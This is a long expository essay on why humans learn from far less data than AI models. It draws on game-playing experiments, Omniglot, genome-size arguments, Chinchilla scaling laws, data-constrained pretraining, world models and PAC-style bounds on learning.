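In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But very general expectations mattered more than knowing what a key is for. Adding decoys that hid where the objects were made players take another 3.4 minutes to finish the plain-block version. Players also took about three minutes longer when they could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike.

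With all the clues masked, people wandered almost at random. So many quit before finishing that the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep people playing. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how long people need.

The researchers also tested a learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity, to check that the new graphics hadn't simply made the game harder to see. They used a smaller game because the main one was too hard for the agent. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, since it had no prior knowledge of any of these. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image and so treats matching patterns alike. Engineers had therefore built one prior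 into the agent's architecture.

This experiment shows that visual clues explain a good part of the human advantage but leave a large remainder. That is a weaker claim than the one it is often cited for, that human speed is mostly prior knowledge. Masking the clues slowed people about elevenfold, to 20 minutes. In a preliminary experiment on a small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the curious agent needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. At the same rate of pressing, 20 minutes comes to roughly 60,000 presses. That is still far fewer than the agent used, and the agent could not solve the game that took people 20 minutes.

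Some of that remainder is also prior knowledge, because no experiment can remove everything an adult knows. Players of the masked game still knew about gravity, cause and effect, and how to control a character, as the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency points out.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a robot and a princess and walked the robot straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

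### Building the knowledge in

The opposite experiment gives a machine the knowledge and measures how fast it learns. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this with an agent called EMPA. It received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it never had to find objects in an image. It also started with a small language for describing games, in which an object may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something. All other changes to objects happen when two of them touch, and there are 14 possible effects, such as one object destroying or collecting the other. The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

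EMPA had to learn which of these rules applied to the game in front of it. Both people and machines saw only coloured blocks, so nothing marked the blue ones as deadly or the yellow one as a key. The agent compared possible sets of rules by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | play) ∝ p(play | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is one complete set of rules, p(θ) is its probability before play begins, and p(play | θ) is how well θ predicts what the agent has seen. EMPA began with the same p(θ) for every set, so its prior knowledge lay in which sets it could consider.

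A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one if each answer eliminates half of the sets that remain. A single collision between two kinds of object can provide several answers. EMPA was built on the assumption that the same collision always has the same result, so it rarely needed to observe one twice.

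The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, measuring efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few steps they took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never finished the rest.

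Tsividis and colleagues warn against treating DDQN as a fair baseline, because people generally finish these games within 1,000 actions, when an algorithm like this is still exploring at random. EMPA also expressed rules in a subset of a language that programmers use to write such games, so the true rules were nearly always among those it could consider. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its concepts less neatly.

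One reader of the LessWrong essay thought this result implies nothing about deep learning, since EMPA is not a deep-learning system. Another replied that it shows human efficiency comes from priors, because ordinary learning methods match people once they have good ones. EMPA shows that the right concepts and a suitable way of using them are enough to learn these games at human speed. It gives no evidence that a neural network could acquire those concepts from data, or of how much data that would take.

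The reply also overstates the role of the priors. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN, even though it still had its concepts. The full agent steered towards objects whose effects it had not yet seen. Prior knowledge reduced the data EMPA needed partly because EMPA used that knowledge to choose what to try next.

### One character from one example

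The best-known test of this research programme uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In the main task, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of results.

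Their own program from 2015, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a procedure for drawing it, with pen strokes and the relations between them. Before the test, it learned how people draw by training on images and pen recordings of other alphabets. It made slightly fewer errors than people, while the neural networks of the time made many more. The gap between BPL and the networks was largest when they trained on only five alphabets, which is closer to the number a person has seen. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network that compares two images part by part.

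| Learner | Errors after preparing on 30 alphabets | Errors after preparing on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Prototypical network (2019 test) | 13.7% | about 30% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated copies as extra characters | 1.75% | 4.9% |

People made errors on at most 4.5 per cent of trials, so the 2021 network beat them after training on 30 alphabets. It made no errors when it could also use the fact that each of the 20 test images showed a different character. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) described recent methods as almost perfect on Omniglot and offered a harder replacement.

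This task no longer separates people from networks, but the five-alphabet column still shows two ways to make up for a shortage of data. BPL had built-in assumptions about how people draw. The network did nearly as well once its designers rotated every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters. Lake and colleagues objected to this practice because no person learns to read from so many characters. They had also challenged researchers to build one program that could recognise characters, break them into strokes, redraw them and invent new ones. By 2019 no new program had attempted all of these tasks.

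### What a genome can hold

Some human priors are presumably inborn, so people often defend today's models by arguing that evolution was our pretraining and that a fair comparison would count those hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to store a pretrained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits. The smaller figure strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his guess for the size of frontier models, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome.

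In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. Naming the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, so a person can't inherit such a list, though a tiny worm with 302 neurons could.

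The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks that evolved wiring rules, more than clever learning, explain why a colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species. Where animals do learn, he argues, they build on this inborn wiring. Young rats have an inborn tendency to form brain cells that respond to particular places, but each rat has to learn those places from experience.

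The size argument rules out people inheriting anything like a trained model's weights, but it doesn't limit how much a short code can reduce the data needed for learning. EMPA's concepts for describing games, for example, would take up very little space, yet they helped it learn hundreds of times faster than DDQN.

Zador's group tested whether a small code can produce a capable network. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one. With a genome 92 times smaller than the larger network, an image classifier scored 76 per cent before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for random weights and 89 per cent after full training.

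The classifier then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score, which surprised the researchers. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from a network for handwritten digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures. A genome from the image classifier cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes over the data to one, which was as good as copying all the original weights. A network can therefore start out skilled at a task without learning it any faster, so a newborn animal's skill is weak evidence that its genes also make it a quick learner.

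*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks that learn a series of tasks. Wiring generated from the small code stayed simple as the networks learned more tasks, while directly trained wiring became more complex for the most recent ones. Simple wiring often generalises better, which may help explain the successful transfers, but simplicity does not measure how many examples the next task needs.

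### Inborn rewards

Genes might also reduce the amount of data people need by specifying what the brain tries to learn. Engineers train a network to reduce a cost function, which measures how badly the network is doing. In pretraining, a language model has one simple cost function, its error in predicting the next token. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. For example, a brain region might first learn to detect faces with a crude rule, such as two dots above a line, and then learn to read expressions in the faces it detects. Each stage would supply training material for the next, so the brain would need only a little outside information.

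Adam Marblestone returned to the idea in a late-2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and called it a "personal hunch". One difficulty is explaining how genes could attach a reward or a fear to things that did not exist when the genes evolved. Marblestone borrows an answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that steers it with innate reactions. Suppose that a small dark thing scuttling towards you makes you flinch. The learning part learns to predict flinches from everything else it knows, and soon the words "there's a spider on your back" trigger the same reaction, even though the genes specified only the original flinch.

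This would fit easily into a small genome, but there is little direct evidence that it explains human speed. According to the LessWrong essay, curiosity is the best-supported case. Agent57, a game-playing system with rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test set, including some where points are very rare. But that result is about final scores, and the agent that needed 4 million key presses in the study by Dubey and colleagues also had a curiosity reward, so curiosity can make a task learnable without making the learning fast. Marblestone has much richer rewards in mind, but he says no one knows which cost function the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, works to reduce. The essay reports that even Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap.

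### What prior knowledge leaves unexplained

Prior knowledge is a good explanation for why an adult learns a platform game in two minutes, but a weaker one for how the adult acquired that knowledge. The human genome is less than a gigabyte, too small to encode most of what a twelve-year-old knows about ladders, keys and other people, so the child must have learned most of it from twelve years of experience. Counting those years makes the comparison with machines fairer, but we then also have to explain how the child learned so much in that time.

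Byrnes argues that if a known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, someone would already have built the system, because it would be far easier than what the car companies do. The essay's optimistic guess is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

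The argument from priors has more trouble explaining how models learn new skills after pretraining. By then, a language model knows more facts than any person, so if prior knowledge were all that mattered, it should learn new skills at least as quickly as people do. It often does for small skills, such as using a new notation. For larger ones, Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers still need examples and grading criteria from at least hundreds of experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If he is right, either a pretrained model's knowledge is less reusable than a person's, or the way the model learns new skills makes poorer use of that knowledge.

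## Can larger models and more computation take the place of data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, while Patel guesses that the largest AI models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about twenty times larger. Larger models also need less data to reach a given level of performance, so models may need more data than people because they are too small, not because of the way they learn. Scaling laws can be used to check this explanation, because they predict how much data a larger model would save.

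### What an infinitely large model would save

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of new text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers chose the constants A, B, α, β and E to fit their results.

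Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Suppose the developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and cuts the data by 1 per cent. The size term A/N^α falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term B/D^β rises by about β per cent of its value. At the best balance these changes cancel, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

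A model with this balance is compute-optimal. Its size term is β/α times its data term, so the two terms add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the data from D to a smaller amount D′ until the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

The saving is therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a reduction of about 7 times. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the figure to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different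 scaling curve, because models train on four to six orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

The saving is this small because only about half of the removable loss in a compute-optimal model comes from its limited size, and adding parameters can't reduce the rest. A model as large as the brain would save even less. On either set of constants, going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion cuts the data needed by a factor of only about 4.

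This calculation assumes a compute-optimal starting model, and many models are far from that. Developers often train a small model on much more text than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter, when the optimum is around 20. For that model, the size term is much larger than the data term, and the same formula gives a data saving of a factor of about 80 with the original constants and 170 with the corrected ones. Much of the gap for small models therefore reflects developers' decision to reduce running costs. Even so, the infinitely large model would need 90 to 190 billion tokens, or roughly 700 to 1,500 times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

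### Does the formula hold when data is scarce?

A defender of the brain-size argument can reply that the formula comes from models trained on plenty of text in a single pass. People have far less data relative to the size of their brains. Counting only words, a twelve-year-old has several hundred thousand synapses per token. Even on Patel's estimate of 100 billion sensory tokens by adulthood, a person has about a thousand synapses per token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens.

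The formula does break down as data becomes scarce, but this hurts the argument, because a very large model trained on very little data with an ordinary recipe does worse than the formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their main fit because some of these large models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others trained with similar computation.

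Newer formulas let size and data interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests, and the gains were clearest where size and data were most unbalanced. The brain-size argument still doesn't work, though. Two models have the same loss when the expression in brackets is the same, and the best balance of size and data still satisfies the same equation, so the formula for the saving doesn't change. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to two large sets of training runs, the saving is about 7.7 and 2.7.

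Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models trained repeatedly on the same text. Under the Chinchilla formula, training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raises every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger models, which weakens the case for using size to make up for a shortage of data.

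None of these fits covers a ratio of parameters to data close to the brain's, so the trends they describe might not hold there. Testing this requires holding the data fixed and measuring how far added computation can improve performance.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* with 200 million tokens of web text, not much more than a twelve-year-old has heard. They began with the usual approach of training larger models and repeating the data, but it soon stopped working. After too many passes a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

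Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps pushing it away from zero. The best strength for the largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. With it, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the researchers could fit a curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

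They then trained several models on the same text, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions to form an ensemble. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated performance of a single model of infinite size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that each model tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, and averaging combines them.

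| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved against the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best settings | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

No one can train the models in the last two rows. The best single model that Kim and colleagues trained saved a factor of 2.09 in data, and their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, saved a factor of 3.75.

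Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so the researchers' last step was distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of older ones. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text and trained a single small model on a mixture of this and the real text. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. More surprisingly, a model trained this way also outperformed a single teacher of its own size, although it had no new real text to learn from.

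The savings appeared at every amount of data up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for the different recipes fell at almost the same rate. So these methods multiply the value of the data by a roughly constant factor. Frank found that children, by contrast, get more out of each additional word as they grow.

### Hundreds of passes

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving so far, a factor of 12.9 with 100 million tokens. The method produces many models without training each from scratch. Training runs in short cycles of two passes over the text, and a copy of the model is saved at the end of each cycle. Each cycle begins with large changes to the weights, which move the model away from its current solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new one. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before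 it, a form of distillation. Finally, the researchers use a small set of unseen text to decide how much each copy's prediction should count. Some copies that are mediocre on their own count heavily because they correct the others.

Most of the reduction in data needed comes from older ideas. The comparison ensemble, eight separate models with 32 passes each, already reached a factor of about 10. With the same 256 passes in total, q0 reached about 12, and with 960 passes it reached 12.9. Kim and colleagues used a different baseline, so multiplying the two results together would be wrong, and they don't show that the field more than doubled its efficiency between them.

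The final ensemble answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. This is clearly better than models usually do with 100 million tokens of training data, but it would still be a poor score for a twelve-year-old. Achieving it required processing the equivalent of 96 billion tokens.

More computation doesn't automatically help. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that with earlier recipes for repeated data, which kept weight decay and other settings fixed, loss falls at first and then rises as the computing budget grows. In their fits, doubling the number of passes over the data calls for about 60 per cent more weight decay. With adjusted settings and ensembles, more computation kept helping throughout their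 experiments. Xu and colleagues got a further saving, by a factor of about 1.3, by also training the model on copies of the text with random words hidden.

### Writing new documents from old ones

Another approach is to use the existing text to generate more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one way of doing this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how to produce the new documents from the training text itself, without a stronger model as a teacher. A search program first finds pairs of documents on related subjects. A model with the same architecture then learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Because one document can have several partners, the model learns to produce varied results instead of copies. Finally, the model writes a new partner for each document in a random sample of the collection, and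 the developers mix the new documents into the training text.

Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, so it makes little use of connections between articles on the same subject. To write a plausible companion to a document, the model has to infer the document's subject and write something different about it. Yang and colleagues interpret this as learning the concepts that related documents share.

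In tests with models of 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, the method beat simple repetition. According to the LessWrong essay, it produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. Because returns diminish, 60 per cent of that improvement would take less than 12 times as much real text. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would take about six times as much.

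### Practising inside a world model

A learner that acts, such as a game-playing program or a robot, gets its data by trying things, and every attempt takes time. It can make fewer real attempts by building a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and practising in that model.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a system that turns the game screen into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict how a given action will change the list and what reward will follow. Before each move, it simulates a handful of possible actions with this model, then uses most of its remaining simulations on the promising ones. As the model improves, the system also revisits old experience and learns from it again.

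On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, the system's median over the 26 Atari games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, according to the LessWrong essay. A few huge wins pull up the mean. In Demon Attack, for example, the system scored 23,000 points and people scored 2,000. In Private Eye, however, it scored only 100 points, against about 70,000 for people. People beat every learning program in the comparison on nine games, including Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. These are mostly games where points are rare or the player has to explore a large area methodically. A world model can help the player learn more from each experience without helping it decide which experiences to seek.

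Minecraft is a harder test, because finding a diamond requires a long series of tasks, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps of play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, according to the paper, but that figure excludes the time they spent learning the game.

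Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. It learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulation (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It was the first program to find diamonds this way. According to the LessWrong essay, the simulation worked nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. This is promising for robots, since video is plentiful and practice is slow and sometimes dangerous. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, so Dreamer 4 reduced the need for practice in the real game more than the need for data.

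Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about people from such methods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if only 100 of those games had to be real and it could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still think the 40 million mattered. A person playing chess in his head takes in little else, so imagined practice uses up waking hours just as real practice does. The objection applies equally to q0, since no child hears everything said to her in childhood 960 times.

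His critic points to hippocampal replay, in which the brain runs through earlier experiences. Much of this happens during sleep, so it takes no waking time. But people sleep for only about a third of their lives, so replay would have to run enormously faster than real life to supply as much practice as the machine gets. One commenter suggested that unconscious simulation might run that fast, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

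### Why cheaper training is not the same as learning from less

AI companies have become much better at training models, but most published estimates of this progress measure compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency. Epoch AI, a research group, defines a gain in compute efficiency as the factor by which better software reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. An Epoch AI author's best guess is that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times, and that much of the gain comes from better data.

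In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the effects of better data and better model recipes. They trained small models using combinations of representative public recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and representative public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

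Neither number measures sample efficiency. When the data improves, the same learner gets better examples. The recent collections were also filtered from enormous amounts of web text, which the token count leaves out. A better recipe can reduce the computation per step without reducing the number of examples needed. q0 saves data by using far more computation, so data efficiency and computational efficiency can move in opposite directions.

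The saving in computation still gives a rough estimate of the saving in data. If model size and data should grow in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla researchers concluded, a recipe that needs 3.7 times less computation needs about 1.9 times fewer parameters and 1.9 times fewer tokens. By this estimate, six years of public improvements to models roughly halved the text needed.

Patel and Han warn that their largest runs were tiny by current standards. Small models have little room for useless text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. They also think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure.

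### Is there an undiscovered algorithm?

Byrnes accepts that the brain-size explanation is coherent. A brain could be something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain both why it learns from so little data and why nobody has built one. He doesn't believe it, partly because brains differ from language models in many other ways. They keep learning throughout life, they plan with a model of the world, and the cortex's wiring looks nothing like a transformer's layers.

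He also doubts that synapses are a good measure of size. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. If he is right, one gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run an AI as capable and fast as a person. He has since said he expects one card to be enough to train it too. A learner that needs so little computation and data would have to work very differently from anything described above.

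His critic on LessWrong thinks we already know the main ingredients, including larger models, world models, replay, synthetic text and better ways to keep learning after training. Human brains have to learn within one lifetime, so evolution favored an enormous network that learns from little data, while companies had plenty of text and trained smaller networks on much more data. Self-driving cars are his clearest example. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, and in the Chinchilla formula a small model has a minimum loss that more driving data can't reduce. He admits that a few ideas are still missing, especially for world models that carry over to new situations, but he expects them to resemble current methods and require more computation.

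A third view, from the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* on the writer Gwern's website, is that brains are vastly oversized networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and carefully filtered data. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and then improve sharply near the end. If so, researchers could easily have missed the improvement, because they usually abandon runs that look bad.

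The experiments support the critic in that nearly every method that has saved data has used more computation, and none suggests that an AI could be trained on a gaming card. But at about the amount of language a child hears, the best combination of known methods needs one-thirteenth as much data as an ordinary recipe, and the resulting model still struggles with grade-school science, which supports Byrnes. The critic can answer that this model was trained only on text, and that nobody has yet combined all his ingredients in one large system.

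## Why does abstraction reduce the data a new task needs?

Most of the methods in the previous section save data by doing more computation with each example. A learner can also save data by having fewer possibilities to choose between, as the game-playing agent EMPA did. A theorem from the 1980s gives the number of examples that is enough to learn from a given number of possibilities, so we can use it to estimate how much data an abstraction saves.

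### Counting the possible rules

Suppose a new clerk has to learn which parcels need a manager's signature. The clerk starts with a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is correct. After seeing m random parcels and being told whether each needs a signature, the clerk adopts any rule in H that fits them all.

Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer for more than a share ε of parcels. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, the clerk needs

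m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the clerk has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a rule that is right for at least 90 per cent of parcels.

Each parcel comes with a form of 20 tick-boxes. There are 2^20 ways to fill in the form, or about a million. An arbitrary rule can give either answer for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The natural logarithm of this number is about 727,000, so the bound is about 7.3 million examples. But suppose the clerk knows that only three things matter (whether the parcel is fragile, whether it is valuable and whether it is going abroad) and can read all three off the form. These features have eight combinations, which leaves 2^8 = 256 possible rules and a bound of 86 examples.

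| What the clerk knows beforehand | Possible rules | Examples needed, by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 7.3 million |
| Certain boxes must be ticked and certain others empty | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| The answer depends on three of the boxes, but not which three | 292,000 | 156 |
| The answer depends on three known features | 256 | 86 |

Most of the reduction in data comes from knowing that the rule is simple. Knowing which three features matter saves only another 70 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, and halving that number saves just seven.

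The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, so a learner may need fewer examples. If all ways of filling in the form are equally common, the clerk will have seen 90 per cent of them after about 2.4 million parcels. With the three known features, about 38 parcels are enough, so the clerk still needs more than 60,000 times as many parcels without them.

### Who pays for the features?

The clerk in the last row first had to learn what makes a parcel fragile. Learning this for one task alone would be pointless, because it would take too many examples. If each feature could be any yes-or-no function of the 20 boxes, learning three features would be as hard as learning three arbitrary rules, and the bound would rise to about 22 million examples.

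The cost makes sense only if many tasks share the features. With T such tasks, the same argument gives a bound for the average error across all of them:

examples per task = (3 × 727,000 + 5.5 × T + 3) / (0.1 × T)

Here 5.5 is the logarithm of 256, the number of possible rules for each task once the features are fixed. With a thousand tasks, each needs about 22,000 examples, compared with 7.3 million for a task learned alone. A later task that depends on the same features needs only 86 examples if the learner has identified those features correctly.

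Features in practice are usually numbers, and theorists have found a similar trade-off there. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied tasks in which each example has d raw measurements but the answer depends on only k combinations of them, plus noise. The combinations are the same for every task, and each task gives them its own weights. If the learner has n₁ examples from each of T earlier tasks and n₂ from the new one, its extra error on the new task is at most on the order of

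dk / (n₁T) + k / n₂

A learner that starts the new task from scratch has an error on the order of d/n₂, where d is the number of input features and n₂ is the number of examples from the new task. A learner that reuses combinations of features learned from earlier tasks has two sources of error. The first is error in learning the combinations, which shrinks as the total number of earlier examples grows. The second is error in learning k weights for the new task, one for each combination.

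Suppose there are 1,000 raw measurements and 10 shared features. Ignoring constant factors, 100 examples of the new task reduce the second term to 0.1, while a learner starting from scratch needs 10,000 examples to reach the same error. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes a total of 100,000 examples from the earlier tasks, such as 100 from each of 1,000 tasks. Each new task then needs 9,900 fewer examples, so after about ten new tasks the total reduction matches the number of examples used to learn the features. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives fast algorithms for learning such features and proves lower limits on the data that any method needs to find them.

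### The earlier tasks must cover the new one

These savings depend on certain conditions. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) analyzes when learning tasks together beats learning them separately, assuming that all tasks are drawn at random from the same source. Under that assumption alone, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the number of earlier tasks, but extra examples of each task don't reduce it further. Du and colleagues point out that Maurer found a case where no method can avoid this limit. More examples of the earlier tasks won't reveal a feature that none of those tasks use.

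Du and colleagues therefore require the earlier tasks to be diverse. Together, the tasks' weights must cover all k features, which takes at least k tasks, and no feature can be too rare. The earlier tasks' inputs must also vary in every way that the new task's inputs do. A representation learned from daytime photographs may fail at night because those photographs don't show how headlights look in the dark. If the earlier inputs cover the new ones only weakly, the error bound grows in proportion. Finally, the earlier tasks and the new one must have features in common.

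A learner can find the features that earlier tasks share without having enough data to solve any of those tasks. For yes-or-no tasks with k shared features, *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) shows that k + 2 examples per task are enough to find the features, given enough tasks. Solving each task to an error of ε takes on the order of k/ε examples. With ten features and a target error of 1 per cent, finding the features takes 12 examples per task, while solving each task takes roughly 1,000.

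### Bags of marbles

The same thing happens in a model of how people form general expectations, described in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007). The paper uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains a single colour, black in some bags and white in others, then draws one black marble from a new bag. Most people would expect all the marbles in that bag to be black, although one marble on its own is very little evidence.

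A hierarchical Bayesian model learns about each bag and about bags in general at the same time. In this one, a number β is the share of black marbles across all bags, and a number α describes how mixed each bag tends to be. A small α means that bags are nearly uniform. After n draws from a new bag, b of them black, the probability that the next marble is black is

(αβ + b) / (α + n)

Before any marbles are drawn, the model's estimates are about 1 for α and 0.5 for β. With these values, after one black marble, the predicted probability that the next marble from the same bag is black is (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. After the model is trained on 20 marbles from each of 10 bags of black marbles and 10 bags of white marbles, its estimate of α is much smaller. One black marble from a new bag now raises the probability to 0.99, which corresponds to an α of about 0.02. If α had stayed at 1, it would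 take 49 black marbles in a row to reach the same probability.

If the earlier bags had been mixed, with between 10 and 40 per cent black marbles, the model would have learned a larger α. A value of about 14 fits that spread, and one black marble would then give only 0.30. So the learner can also use general knowledge to recognise when a single example means little. People make the same distinction. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues describe, participants imagined meeting one obese, brown-skinned member of an unfamiliar people on a Pacific island. They concluded that most of the islanders had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity.

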